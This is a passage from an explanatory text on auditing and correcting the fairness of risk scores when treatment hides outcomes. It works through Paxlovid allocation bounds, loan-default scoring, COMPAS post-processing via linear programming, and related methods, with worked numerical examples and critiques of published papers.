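Byun, Sam and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, study the share of people in need who get a treatment:

P(D = 1 | Y0 = 1, A = a).

This is the missed-need half of counterfactual equalized odds, applied to the decision D instead of the flag S.

Suppose 90 of 100 patients would die without treatment, and doctors treat 50, but nobody knows how they chose them. Only 10 patients would survive untreated, so between 40 and 50 of the treated patients were in need. Treatment therefore reached between 40/90 = 44% and 50/90 = 56% of the patients in need.

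Byun and colleagues take the figure of 90 from a period before the treatment existed, when every recorded outcome was an untreated outcome. They don't need any outcomes from after the treatment arrived, which helps when those take years to appear.

In general, if a share r of a group would have the bad outcome without treatment and a share t gets treatment, the treatment rate among those who need it is at least (t + r − 1)/r and at most t/r, with both limits kept between 0 and 100%. If 30% of patients would die without treatment and doctors treat 30%, the range runs from 0 to 100%, so the auditor learns nothing about the rate.

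Recorded facts can narrow the range, as in this invented example:

| | Older | Younger | All |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Patients | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Would die without treatment | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Got treatment | 40 | 5 | 45 |
| Fewest treated patients who were in need | 35 | 0 | 35 |
| Most treated patients who were in need | 40 | 5 | 45 |

From the totals alone, all 45 treated patients could be among the 50 who would have survived untreated, so the range is 0 to 90%. Splitting the patients by age raises the lower limit to 70% (35/50), because only five older patients would have survived untreated.

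### Setting a limit with γ

When these bounds are too wide, the auditor can limit how far hidden facts influenced the decision. Byun and colleagues do this with a number γ (gamma), which is at least 1:

1/γ ≤ P(D = 1 | Y0 = 0, X = x) / P(D = 1 | Y0 = 1, X = x) ≤ γ.

The ratio compares the chances of treatment for two kinds of people with identical records, those who would do well without treatment and those who wouldn't. If γ is 1.2, neither kind is more than 1.2 times as likely as the other to get treatment. A γ of 1 means that hidden facts made no difference, and an infinite γ gives the bounds above.

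To get the new bounds, call the ratio k and the treatment rate among people in need p. The rate among everyone else is then k × p, so the overall rate is t = p·r + k·p·(1 − r), which gives

p = t / (r + k(1 − r)).

Setting k to γ gives the lowest possible p, and setting it to 1/γ gives the highest. The auditor keeps the earlier limits wherever they are tighter. For the 100 patients of whom 90 would die, t is 0.5 and r is 0.9:

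| γ | Lowest treatment rate among people in need | Highest |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 1.2 | 49% | 51% |
| 2 | 45% | 53% |
| No limit | 44% | 56% |

The limit matters much more when few people are in need. If 1% of patients would die and 10% get treatment, the range without a limit is 0 to 100%, but with a γ of 1.2 it is 8% to 12%.

### Who got Paxlovid

Byun and colleagues used this method to audit the allocation of Paxlovid, an antiviral drug for COVID-19. Their data came from 76 American data-sharing centres with records of 18.4 million patients, 7.1 million of whom had confirmed COVID-19.

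They kept outpatients who had tested positive, met the official eligibility rules for Paxlovid and took no medicine that ruled it out. They dropped sites where fewer than 10% of patients got the drug, since those sites might not have recorded every prescription. This left 87,584 patients from before the drug was available and 77,412 from the later period, which ran from 22 December 2021, when regulators first authorised the drug, to 31 May 2023.

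The bad outcome was death. The recorded facts were age, diabetes, obesity and any history of heart failure, chronic obstructive lung disease, peripheral vascular disease or heart attack.

| | Got Paxlovid once it was available | Died, before it was available |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| White patients | 12.7% | 1.2% |
| Black patients | 8.1% | 1.7% |
| Asian patients | 15.7% | 1.0% |

With no limit on the hidden cause's influence, the bounds were uninformative. In every group, far more patients got the drug than would have died without it, so all of those in need could have received it. But enough patients went without the drug that all of those in need could also have been among them.

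If γ is at most 1.11, the possible rates for Black patients in need all lie below those for White patients. The same is true relative to Asian patients for γ up to 1.21.

The overall rates in the table give a rough idea of the calculation. At a γ of 1.11, the rate would be at least 11.5% among White patients in need and at most 9.0% among Black patients in need. Using only these rates, the ranges would meet at a γ of about 1.26, or 1.40 for the comparison with Asian patients. The published thresholds are lower because the analysis behind them adjusts for the recorded facts and includes 95% confidence intervals.

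### Is 1.11 a lot?

Nobody can estimate γ from the data, so Byun and colleagues compared it with the influence of diabetes, which was recorded. They trained a model to predict who got Paxlovid, then compared each patient's predicted chance of getting it with and without diabetes. The two predictions never differed by a factor of more than 1.09. They conclude that a hidden cause would have to influence treatment more than diabetes does to explain the racial gaps.

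The comparison is fair in one respect, because a hidden fact that changes anyone's chance of treatment by a factor of at most 1.09 can't push γ above 1.09, however well it predicts death. But 1.09 is close to 1.11, and the diabetes figure comes without a margin of error. Two independent hidden causes, each as influential as diabetes, could together raise γ to 1.09 × 1.09 = 1.19, enough to close the gap with White patients but not the gap with Asian patients.

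Diabetes may also be a weak benchmark. Everyone in the study already qualified for the drug, so having diabetes may not have changed a doctor's decision much. Age would have been a useful second benchmark. Vaccination, which isn't among the seven recorded facts, could plausibly affect both a patient's risk and the decision to prescribe.

However, the ranges meet at 1.11 only in a very unfavourable case, where hidden factors made the drug more likely to go to patients at lower risk among White people and to patients at higher risk among Black people. Because deaths are so rare, a hidden cause that worked the same way in both groups would change both rates by nearly the same factor, and the gap would remain. The finding is therefore more robust than the comparison with diabetes suggests, unless there is reason to think that doctors used hidden information differently for the two groups.

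The audit also assumes that two things stayed the same after the drug arrived. One is the risk of death without the drug among patients with the same recorded facts. Byun and colleagues expect this to hold when the biological causes of risk haven't changed. That is doubtful for COVID-19, because the Omicron variant spread across the United States in the same weeks that Paxlovid arrived, and more and more people had some immunity.

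This particular failure would hardly affect the result. If the death rate among White patients had halved, the 11.5% in the rough calculation would change by less than 0.01 percentage points.

The other, more important assumption is that, within each racial group, the patients who would die without the drug had the same mix of ages and illnesses in both periods. The method needs this because it uses the earlier mix to average the later treatment rates. If vaccines had protected older people most, younger patients would make up a larger share of those who needed the drug in the later period, and the averages would give them too little weight.

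Even if every assumption holds, the audit doesn't show what caused the gap. Doctors may have prescribed the drug less often to Black patients, but late tests, distant pharmacies or refusals would produce the same figures.

### Limiting outcomes instead of decisions

It is hard to judge how much more likely a doctor was to treat one of two patients with identical records. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) instead sets a limit on how much the missing outcomes could differ from the recorded outcomes of similar people.

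For a score that predicts untreated risk, the missing outcomes are those of treated people. Write m(x) for the share of untreated people with facts x who had the bad outcome, e(x) for the chance of treatment, and δ(x) for the extra risk that treated people would have faced without it. The untreated risk for everyone with those facts is then

r0(x) = m(x) + e(x)·δ(x).

Exchangeability sets δ(x) to zero. In the earlier example, 100 people were alike on every recorded fact. Forty were treated, and 20 of the other 60 did badly. With no assumptions, the risk for all 100 if none had been treated lies between 20% and 60%. If the treated people's risk without treatment would have been between two-thirds and one and a half times that of the untreated people, the range narrows to between 29% and 40%.

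Rambachan and colleagues tested the method on 372,346 personal loan applications to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia between 2017 and 2019. About a third led to a loan, and 2% of those loans defaulted within five months. The other applicants have no repayment record because the bank refused them or they turned down its offer, perhaps for a better one elsewhere.

The researchers trained a score on the funded loans and compared its accuracy for applicants above and below the median income. The score was less accurate for the poorer half, with an average squared error of 0.169 compared with 0.136 for the richer half. This gap remains unless unfunded applicants were at least 1.69 times as likely to default as similar funded ones. The 1.69 can't be compared with the 1.11 for Paxlovid, because the Paxlovid figure limits how much a hidden cause could affect decisions, not outcomes.

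The conclusion depends heavily on the measure of accuracy. The score ranked applicants about equally well in both halves, with an AUC of 0.616 in the poorer half and 0.603 in the richer. If unfunded applicants could be up to 1.25 times as likely to default, the ranges for the two halves overlap almost completely.

The squared errors are also surprisingly large, since giving every applicant a 2% risk would produce a squared error of about 0.02. Much of the gap may therefore come from bad scaling of the predictions, which does not affect AUC, rather than from poorer information about people on low incomes.

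Hidden differences can also change who gets a loan. The researchers built a second score that allowed unfunded applicants to be up to twice as likely to default. If the bank lent only to the safest third of applicants, switching to this score would reverse the decision on 10.1% of all applications.

### Fourteen datasets under stress

Fawkes and colleagues, whose survey found that outcome-altering policies are common in benchmark datasets, also measured how easily such problems could change the result of a fairness audit. They assumed an auditor who sees only each person's group, outcome and prediction. On each of 14 datasets they trained 18 classifiers, one for each combination of three kinds of model and six fairness constraints.

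They represent an outcome-altering policy as a yes-or-no treatment that never lowers the outcome, and they vary the treatment's average effect. A solver then searches every causal model that fits both the recorded frequencies and an assumed causal graph, and finds the largest unfairness any of them allows. Their outcome of interest is the one with the policy in force, so an auditor of untreated risk would have to adapt the method.

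A small example with untreated outcomes shows why modest effects can matter so much. Two groups have 1,000 people each. In each group, 200 people have a recorded bad outcome and the score flags 160 of them, so it misses 20%. It also flags 80 of the other 800. Treatment prevented a bad outcome for another 50 people in each group.

In the worst case, the score flags none of those 50 people in the first group and all 50 in the second. It then misses 90 of the 250 people at risk in the first group (36%) and 40 of 250 in the second (16%), so a treatment that changes the outcome for only 5% of people can hide a gap of 20 percentage points.

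Across the datasets, predictive parity was the most fragile criterion on average. Equalized odds came next. It was more fragile than either of its error rates alone because the researchers scored it by the worse of the two. Equal flag rates were the most robust.

Which fairness measures were most fragile varied between datasets. Parity among flagged people was especially fragile in the COMPAS data, for instance, while parity among unflagged people and equal false negative rates tended to do worst in the law-school and student data.

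Data problems also compound. The researchers examined a classifier trained to satisfy equalized odds on a standard income dataset. When they allowed up to 5% of labels to be wrong and up to 5% of the population to be missing, the worst-case unfairness reached the highest value the measure can take.

These results show the range of unfairness that the data allow, not an estimate of how unfair the classifiers are. The 20-point gap in the two-group example requires treatment to have rescued only unflagged people in one group and only flagged people in the other, which is possible but odd. A wide range means that the three columns of data aren't enough to show that the score is fair. An auditor who had more recorded facts, or knew something about who got the treatment, could often rule out the worst cases.

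Fawkes and colleagues also warn that an unrealistic assumption can make the range reassuringly narrow. They advise starting the analysis with few assumptions, then adding others one at a time to see which ones most affect the result.

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) leaves equal flag rates out of its analysis because they can be computed without labels. That robustness isn't a reason to choose the criterion either, because it can still be the wrong goal, as it was in the school district where minority pupils had twice the need.

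### Improvements that hold whatever the missing outcomes are

Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) show in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* that an auditor who can't justify any limit on the hidden cause's effect may still be able to prove from the records that a better rule exists. They look for a rule that makes fewer errors in both groups without widening the gap in flag rates, whatever the missing outcomes are.

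There are many ways to fill in the missing outcomes, but an auditor provably needs to check only one. The auditor assumes that the current rule is right about every person whose outcome is missing. This assumption favours the current rule as much as possible, so an alternative rule that performs better under it would perform better however the missing outcomes were filled in.

Imagine 100 similar loan applicants whom a bank's rule flags as likely to default. Sixty got loans anyway, and 55 of them repaid. Suppose all 40 without loans would have defaulted, which is the worst case for removing the flags. Keeping the flags then produces 55 errors, while removing them produces 5 + 40 = 45. Removing the flags therefore produces at least 10 fewer errors, even though nobody knows what the 40 would have done.

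Liu and colleagues combine many such changes into a single rule and find the largest improvement they can guarantee to both groups. They have American employment law in mind, under which a selection procedure can be unlawful if a less discriminatory alternative would serve the employer equally well. The same test would work for untreated outcomes if the auditor counted those outcomes as missing for people who were treated.

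If the test finds no such rule, the current one could still be improvable, because the result shows only that it couldn't be improved under some possible set of missing outcomes. The test also measures fairness by flag rates and accuracy by total errors, so a rule that passes could still miss more people in need in one group than in another. The paper is a preliminary draft from October 2026, and software and applications to real data are still in progress.

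*Learning Risk Scores Robust to Unobserved Confounders* (Edmonds, Ye and colleagues, 2026) builds the uncertainty into training. Its starting example is homelessness services, where caseworkers decide who gets housing partly from conversations they never log. A caseworker may notice that someone has no friends to fall back on and move that person up the list. People with the same survey answers who didn't get housing were then better off in ways the data don't show. A score trained on those who didn't get housing therefore underestimates the risk for the people caseworkers worried about most.

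Ordinary weighting relies on each person's estimated chance of going without housing. Edmonds and colleagues instead let the weights vary within a limit and choose the score that fits best under the worst weights. They also require the weights to agree with the data, so if a fifth of people went without housing, the average weight must be five. On partly simulated data, the method cut calibration error by up to 28.9% compared with traditional methods and by up to 9.8% compared with the best existing one.

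Some published bounds are estimates that the true value can exceed. *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (2026) estimates an upper limit on a model's error in a wider population than the one in its data. In synthetic tests, the true error was within this limit about 90% of the time, compared with 31% for a simple weighting method.

### How many people a treatment harms

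In the job-training example, the trial could show only that the training harmed between 0 and 30% of people. As with treatment rates, recorded facts can narrow the range.

Suppose the trial included two kinds of people in equal numbers:

| | Job without training | Job with training | Most who could be harmed |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Recently employed | 90% | 95% | 5% |
| Long out of work | 10% | 45% | 10% |
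| Everyone | 50% | 70% | 7.5% |

Among the recently employed, only 5% are without a job after training, so training can have harmed at most 5% of them. Among those long out of work, only 10% would have had a job without training, so it can have harmed at most 10%. The upper limit for everyone is therefore 7.5% instead of 30%.

*Path-specific harm decomposition* (Yan, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to bound two kinds of harm separately. A cancer drug may harm a patient directly, which means it would worsen their health even if side effects stayed as they would have been under standard care. It may also harm them indirectly, through the side effects it causes. The distinction matters to a hospital that could treat the side effects and keep using the drug.

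Direct and indirect harm don't add up to the total harm. In one of the paper's examples, the direct effect harms half the patients and the indirect effect harms the other half, but in each patient the other effect cancels the harm, so nobody ends up worse off.

Separating the paths also requires a stronger assumption than bounding the total does, namely that nothing hidden influences both the side effects and the final outcome. Randomly assigning the drug doesn't ensure this, because the side effects themselves are not randomly assigned. So far, Yan and colleagues have demonstrated the method in numerical experiments.

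### Data that would settle more

Random assignment is the best replacement for these assumptions. A school with too few tutors, for example, could assign some tutoring places by lottery. The lottery needn't include everyone, but its results apply only to the kinds of pupils who entered.

Records from before a treatment existed are the next best source, and they are enough for some questions. Every outcome in them is untreated, so an auditor can run a score on them to find its error rates on untreated outcomes. This requires no assumption about who gets the treatment, but the people and their risks must have stayed much the same. Records from a similar region where the treatment isn't available can be used in the same way. The Paxlovid audit still needed bounds because it was about who got the drug, and nobody could have got it in the earlier period.

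A child welfare hotline can't hold a lottery for investigations, but it may assign calls to whichever worker is free. If so, every worker gets a similar mix of families, and differences between strict and lenient workers become evidence. Suppose two workers each take 100 calls:

| | Strict worker | Lenient worker |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Calls investigated | 60 | 10 |
| Calls screened out | 40 | 90 |
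| Screened out and followed by another call | 15 | 27 |
| Possible untreated risk | 15% to 75% | 27% to 37% |

Each range allows for any outcome among the investigated families. Because both workers have the same mix of calls, the true risk must lie in both ranges, so it is between 27% and 37%. Rambachan and colleagues show how to use such comparisons in their bounds, and mention judges, hiring managers and the day a patient reaches hospital as other sources of them.

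The worker must affect the family only through the decision to investigate. A lenient worker who rings families to offer advice would break this condition. If the two ranges had not overlapped, the auditor would know that either an assumption was wrong or chance had made the two sets of calls differ.

A related outcome can also help if it is on record for everyone. A bank that refused someone a mortgage may be able to see whether that person defaulted on a credit card. Rambachan and colleagues derive bounds from such records by assuming that card defaults match mortgage defaults equally often for people who got a mortgage and similar people who didn't. The assumption could fail, because repaying a mortgage may leave people with less money for their cards.

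## Correcting a risk score on untreated outcomes

An engineer can use estimates of untreated outcomes to correct a score as well as audit it. Coston and colleagues found that correcting on recorded outcomes can create new gaps in the error rates on untreated outcomes. Mishler and colleagues developed a method that equalises these error rates instead, for users whose goal is counterfactual equalized odds. Like other post-processing methods, it works on a finished score, provided the score produces a yes-or-no flag.

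### Choosing four probabilities

The method adapts the post-processing of Hardt, Price and Srebro, which changes flags at random using four probabilities, one for each combination of group and old flag. S′ is the new flag, and θ(a, s) is the probability that someone in group a (0 or 1) with old flag s ends up flagged. If θ(a, 0) is 0 and θ(a, 1) is 1 in both groups, no flag changes.

The engineer chooses the four probabilities by solving this problem:

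Minimise w⁺·P(Y0 = 0, S′ = 1) + w⁻·P(Y0 = 1, S′ = 0)

subject to

0 ≤ θ(a, s) ≤ 1 for every a and s

|cFPR′(0) − cFPR′(1)| ≤ ε⁺

|cFNR′(0) − cFNR′(1)| ≤ ε⁻.

The loss, the quantity to minimise, is the share of people wrongly flagged plus the share wrongly left unflagged, each multiplied by a weight for how much that error matters. If both weights are 1, the loss is the share of people misclassified. The first constraint keeps the probabilities between 0 and 1. The other two limit the gaps between the groups in the new false positive and false negative rates. A limit of 0 requires exact equality, and a limit of 1 allows any gap.

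The new rates follow from the old ones:

cFPR′(a) = θ(a, 0)·(1 − cFPR(a)) + θ(a, 1)·cFPR(a)

cFNR′(a) = (1 − θ(a, 0))·cFNR(a) + (1 − θ(a, 1))·(1 − cFNR(a)).

For example, the people the new score misses are those the old score missed and the new one still doesn't flag, plus those the old score caught but the new one doesn't flag. (The paper's main text omits the "1 −" before θ(a, 1) in the second formula, but the appendix gives it correctly.) These formulas only multiply each probability by a known number, so this is a linear program, which standard software solves almost instantly.

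The engineer calculates the old error rates once, using the doubly robust estimator described earlier and detailed records of treatments and outcomes. After that, calculating the corrected score requires only a person's group and old flag.

The engineer has to estimate the gaps, so the corrected score can exceed the limits by chance. Mishler and colleagues prove that, if the underlying models are accurate enough, the excess shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size, so quadrupling the data roughly halves it.

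### What the correction does in the school district

In the school district described earlier, with a tutoring strength of 0.8, the score flags 46% of the minority pupils and 58% of the majority pupils who would fail without a tutor. It flags 10% of the other pupils in each group. If the district requires exact equality and counts both kinds of error equally, the program's best solution leaves the minority's flags unchanged, cancels 21% of the majority's flags at random and adds flags to 2.4% of unflagged majority pupils.

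| | Minority | Majority |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Pupils who would fail without a tutor | 120 | 140 |
| Of these, flagged before the correction | 56 (46%) | 81 (58%) |
| Of these, flagged after the correction | 56 (46%) | 65 (46%) |
| Other pupils flagged, before and after | 18 of 180 (10%) | 56 of 560 (10%) |

The groups now have equal error rates, but 16 majority pupils in need have lost their flags and no minority pupil has gained one. The program uses only a pupil's group and whether the score flagged them, so it could only add flags at random among unflagged minority pupils. Only 28% of those pupils need a tutor, so most of the added flags would go to pupils who don't need one. The district needs a better score to find the ones who do.

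### Correcting COMPAS

Mishler and colleagues tried the method on COMPAS data for 3,175 Black and 2,103 White defendants from Broward County. They treated a COMPAS score of 5 or more out of 10 as a high-risk flag, gave both errors a weight of 1 and limited each gap to 5 percentage points. They chose the probabilities using half the data and tested the result on the other half.

The program left low-risk Black defendants and high-risk White defendants as they were. It cleared 9% of the high-risk flags for Black defendants and added flags to 23% of low-risk White defendants. The new rates follow from the old ones, apart from small rounding differences:

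| | Before | Calculation | After |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| False positive rate, Black defendants | 43% | 0.91 × 43% | 39% |
| False positive rate, White defendants | 24% | 24% + 0.23 × 76% | 42% |
| False negative rate, Black defendants | 30% | 30% + 0.09 × 70% | 36% |
| False negative rate, White defendants | 53% | 0.77 × 53% | 41% |

By these figures, the gap in false positive rates falls from 19 percentage points to about 3, and the gap in false negative rates falls from 23 to about 5. The paper's table appears to have the two rows of gaps swapped, so it is safer to calculate the gaps from each group's rates.

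The loss rises from 0.36 to 0.39, or three more errors per 100 defendants. The correction changes about 9% of all flags. If the estimated rates hold for everyone in the data, it would remove the high-risk flag from about 120 to 200 Black defendants and add it to about 260 to 370 White defendants, so more defendants would be flagged overall.

The test data aren't precise enough to show that the correction met the 5-point limit. The 95% confidence intervals extend to a false positive rate 10 points lower for Black defendants than for White defendants, and a false negative rate 12 points lower.

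Those intervals also assume exchangeability, which is why Mishler and colleagues offer the analysis only as an illustration. They had only each defendant's sex, age band, number of prior crimes and type of charge, and a judge may know much more. They note that a short list of facts could still be enough if the decision depends largely on the score.

The three-day cutoff for detention is also rough, because the data don't show whether a court released someone before trial. Florida generally requires a bail hearing within 48 hours, but some defendants counted as detained may have been granted bail and taken longer to post it.

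Most of any error in the estimated rates remains after the correction. If the original false positive rate for White defendants were 10 points higher than estimated, the corrected rate would be 7.7 points higher than expected. An engineer should therefore check how much a hidden cause could change the estimated rates before relying on the correction.

### Flagging everyone or no one

A rule that flags nobody satisfies counterfactual equalized odds, because its false positive rate is zero and its false negative rate is 100% in every group. A rule that flags everyone satisfies it too. The program can return either rule if it gives much more weight to one kind of error than the other.

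This happened with the Allegheny County child welfare data. Mishler and colleagues first removed the roughly 20% of calls that workers were almost certain to investigate. They then trained a model of untreated risk and set it to flag the riskiest 25% of calls. The model was already nearly fair, with estimated gaps between Black and White families of 2 percentage points in the false positive rate and 9 in the false negative rate. They limited both gaps to 1 point and varied the weights.

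The program flagged almost nobody when wrong flags counted more than 1.5 times as much as missed families, and everyone when missed families counted more than twice as much as wrong flags. Between those weights, it changed very little.

The reason is that the program can't distinguish between families in the same group with the same original flag. Ignoring the fairness limits, flagging all of them is worthwhile only if their average untreated risk is above w⁺/(w⁺ + w⁻). If wrong flags count 1.5 times as much as missed families, this threshold is 60%, so flagging stops being worthwhile when the originally flagged families average less than that. If missed families count twice as much as wrong flags, the threshold is one third, and the program flags everyone when even the originally unflagged families average more than that.

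The school district's score has the same weakness. Under exact equality, the program would flag no pupils if a wrong flag counted twice as much as a missed pupil, and every pupil if a missed pupil counted five times as much as a wrong flag. A district might well consider a missed pupil five times worse than an unnecessary offer of tutoring, but it can't tutor everyone. An engineer should therefore check the number of flags as well as the gaps, and could add a limit on flags to the program.

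### The cost of exact equality

Mishler and colleagues simulated a population to measure, without relying on estimates, how much equalising error rates raises a score's loss. Under the most accurate score possible, false positive rates differed between groups by about 23 percentage points and false negative rates by about 40. Requiring the rates to be exactly equal raised the loss from 0.24 to 0.34.

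They describe this increase in errors as not substantial, but ten more errors for every 100 people is an increase of about 40%, which many hospitals or courts would find hard to accept. Looser limits add fewer errors, and limiting the gap in false positives added fewer than limiting the gap in false negatives. For COMPAS, exact equality raised the loss to about 0.40 and changed just under 20% of the flags.

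How much accuracy a correction loses depends on the score as well as the limits. Mishler and colleagues point out that if a score predicts untreated outcomes badly, a correction could make it more accurate. This was impossible in their simulation because the score was already the best available.

### Deciding by lottery

Under the COMPAS correction, two White defendants with identical records and low-risk scores can get different flags by chance. The correction also ignores differences between low-risk scores. A White defendant with a score of 1 has the same 23% chance of a new flag as one with a score of 4, because the program uses only the "low risk" label for both.

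*Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds* (Small, Sokol and colleagues, 2023) shows that a similar lottery can give odd results when a lender applies it to credit scores. White applicants with scores of 25 and 49.5 both have a 50% chance of a loan, although the first is 6.6 times as likely to default. An applicant with a score of 24.5 has no chance, though only 1.03 times as likely to default as the one with 25. Some Black applicants have a 97.2% chance, which no White applicant gets, and no Black applicant has a 50% chance.

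Small and colleagues propose replacing the fixed probability with one that rises smoothly with the score, and limiting how steeply it can rise. Applicants with similar scores then have similar chances, and those with better scores have better chances. In tests on credit and COMPAS data, this kept the groups' error rates equal without reducing accuracy. Decisions are still partly random, and the method requires the original score rather than just a flag. The tests used recorded outcomes, so an engineer who wanted equal error rates on untreated outcomes would first have to estimate the rates at each score.

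### Making one group worse off

Philosophers call equality achieved by making the better-off worse off "levelling down". The school district is a pure case, because the correction takes flags from majority pupils who need tutors and gives nothing to minority pupils. COMPAS is less clear-cut. The correction makes White defendants who wouldn't reoffend much more likely to be flagged, but it also flags more of those who would. Black defendants who wouldn't reoffend become only 4 percentage points less likely to be flagged.

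Liu and colleagues give a test for whether such sacrifices can arise. They compare two sets of rules. The first contains the rules whose accuracy can't be improved for one group without reducing it for another. The second applies the same standard but counts fairness alongside each group's accuracy. If the two sets are the same, a decision maker who cares about fairness never has to accept needlessly inaccurate predictions. If they differ, the decision maker may prefer a rule that is less accurate for one group, or even both, because it narrows the gap between them, and whether to accept that loss is an ethical choice.

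In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) replicated the kind of score that a public college in Ontario uses to predict which new students won't finish their programmes. Using 168,550 student records, they tried six corrections that need no access to the inside of the model. The corrections shifted errors between groups but didn't consistently reduce the disparities. Two of them favoured groups that were already advantaged, because the researchers' versions treated smaller groups as disadvantaged, regardless of those groups' results.

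They recommend judging a correction by which students it adds to or removes from an adviser's list. Even this is difficult for the smallest groups. Only 154 students were in the "Unknown Gender" category, which combined non-binary students with those whose gender was missing, so any error rate for them is very uncertain.

The college had run support programmes, but McConvey and colleagues had no record of which students received help, so they measured errors against outcomes that the support may have changed. The linear program wouldn't have solved this, because it also requires a record of who was treated. A college that wants to correct its score on untreated outcomes must keep that record and give it to whoever makes the correction.

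### Using race or sex in the decision

The corrected COMPAS rule explicitly flags some low-risk defendants because they are White. Many people would object to this even if it made the error rates equal. Some laws also restrict the use of characteristics like race in decisions, though the rules vary by country and purpose. According to McConvey and colleagues, Canadian human rights frameworks allow institutions to use demographic data to promote equity, and the main legal concern is discriminatory results.

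An engineer could leave group membership out of the program and use the same two probabilities for everyone. This would reduce each gap, but it would also reduce, by the same factor, the score's ability to separate people who would have the bad outcome from people who wouldn't. Cutting the 23-point gap in the COMPAS data to 5 points would remove about 78% of that ability, making the flag much less useful for everyone.

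*CAFP* (Arévalo and Oliva, 2026) proposes another way to avoid separate rules, which is to run the model twice for each person, once with each group label, and average the two predictions. On three standard datasets, this cut the gap in flag rates by up to 38% and the average gap in error rates by up to 45%, while accuracy stayed within half a percentage point of the original model's.

Their gaps concern recorded outcomes, so the method doesn't account for the effects of treatment. It also changes nothing if the model doesn't take group membership as an input, because the two predictions are then identical.

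Averaging can even create unfairness. In the car insurance example, the prediction 10X − 20A used race to correct for a preference for red cars, and it was 40 accidents per 1,000 for the driver in either group. Averaging over the two group labels gives 10X − 10, which is 50 for the same driver in group 1 and 30 in group 0. The method changes the group label but keeps X fixed, although X would also have been different in the other group.

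### Building fairness into training

Mishler and colleagues had to build a score for the child welfare data anyway, so they recommend training a fair one from the start instead of training an unfair one and then flipping its flags. Training can use everything on record to determine which predictions to change, whereas the linear program uses only the group and the old flag.

Mishler and Kennedy (2021), in *FADE*, developed a method for doing this. The engineer starts with several models, which can include an existing commercial score, and looks for the best weighted combination of them. The best combination f minimises

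E[(f − Y0)²] + λ₁·(gap 1)² + λ₂·(gap 2)² + …

The first term is the average squared error on untreated outcomes. Each remaining term penalises a gap between groups, and a larger λ penalises that gap more heavily. In practice, the doubly robust estimate φ replaces Y0. The engineer can instead set firm limits on the gaps and minimise the error, or limit the error and minimise the gaps.

A simple formula gives the best weights for any set of penalties, so the engineer can try many. Mishler and Kennedy used 11 values for each of three penalties, which makes 1,331 combinations. In a simulation, an ordinary laptop trained and evaluated the models for all of these combinations in under ten seconds. The engineer can then see how much each reduction in unfairness would lower accuracy, and choose among the models.

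They also tested the method on COMPAS. Their new models used only each defendant's age and number of prior arrests. The gaps in the table are differences in generalised error rates, which use the average score instead of the share of people flagged.

| | Average squared error | Gap in false positives | Gap in false negatives |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Same average risk for everyone | 0.26 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
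| COMPAS | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Logistic regression | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Best combination without penalties | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

Even without a fairness penalty, a basic logistic regression was more accurate than COMPAS and had smaller gaps. With penalties, many combinations brought any one gap to zero with little loss of accuracy. These results would give a court a good case for replacing the COMPAS score rather than randomly flipping its flags.

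All of these models predict poorly, however. Giving every defendant the same risk produces an error of 0.26, and the best models reduce that by only 0.04. Mishler and Kennedy also had only about 1,040 defendants in each part of the data, so the best of their 1,331 combinations may look good partly by luck. In a separate test on incomes, the results for their chosen models changed by no more than about 0.005 on fresh data, but that dataset was much larger. They rely on exchangeability too, and leave the effect of hidden causes for later work.

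The score has no randomness, so two people with the same records get the same score. But equal average scores don't guarantee equal error rates once a court uses a threshold to turn scores into flags. One group's scores might cluster just below the threshold while the other's are spread on both sides of it, so the engineer has to check the gaps between the groups again after choosing a threshold.

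Imposing fairness during training isn't always better than post-processing. *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (2022) compared the two ways of imposing equalized odds on recorded outcomes and found very similar results in its main experiments. In further experiments, post-processing tended to do worse for the minority group.

### Later methods

Few methods correct a score on untreated outcomes. In 2021, Mishler and Kennedy knew of only two others, the linear program and a method by Coston and colleagues that looks for the fairest model within a limit on accuracy. Coston's method also involves chance, because it picks a model at random from a set for each prediction.

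Later papers develop the statistical theory. *Doubly Robust Counterfactual Classification* (2023) shows how to train a classifier for untreated outcomes under constraints that are known in advance. Limits on error-rate gaps are harder because the engineer has to estimate the gaps, and the paper leaves these limits for future work. *Semiparametric Inference for Counterfactual Regression under Intervention-Driven Shift* (2025) allows fairness constraints on a counterfactual risk score. One of its examples requires average predicted risk to be similar across groups, even if their needs differ.

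Methods for more than two groups are less developed. Wastvedt and colleagues measure the average and largest gaps across all combinations of characteristics such as race and sex, but they don't offer a correction. The linear program could be extended by adding two probabilities for each additional group. With two races and two sexes, it would need eight probabilities and limits on the gaps between six pairs of groups, and some groups might contain very few people.

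Equalising error rates also doesn't resolve their conflict with predictive parity. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) uses random flips to equalise the error rates, then removes the conflict by changing the stakes of being flagged. This works only if people change their behaviour in response to those stakes, and a correction based on past records can't establish that they do.

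## Checking what the corrected rule does to people

A decision rule can meet a counterfactual fairness criterion exactly and still be worse than another available rule, even to people who care about the disadvantaged group. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, prove that this normally happens under most of the criteria described so far. Their running example is a college that wants its students to graduate and also wants more students from an underrepresented group, which they call the target group.

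### An admissions example

In this illustrative version, each group has 160 applicants, of whom 80 would graduate if admitted. The college has 160 places. It can't tell who would graduate, but it can use its records to divide each group into a stronger and a weaker half. The records predict graduation better for the majority.

| Chance of graduating if admitted | Majority | Target group |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
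| Stronger half (80 applicants) | 90% | 60% |
| Weaker half (80 applicants) | 10% | 40% |

A college cares about what happens to the people it admits, so the relevant outcome here is Y1, and Y1 = 1 is good. Counterfactual equalized odds then requires the college to admit the same share of would-be graduates from each group, and the same share of everyone else. (Nilforoshan and colleagues say their results extend to versions that use Y0.)

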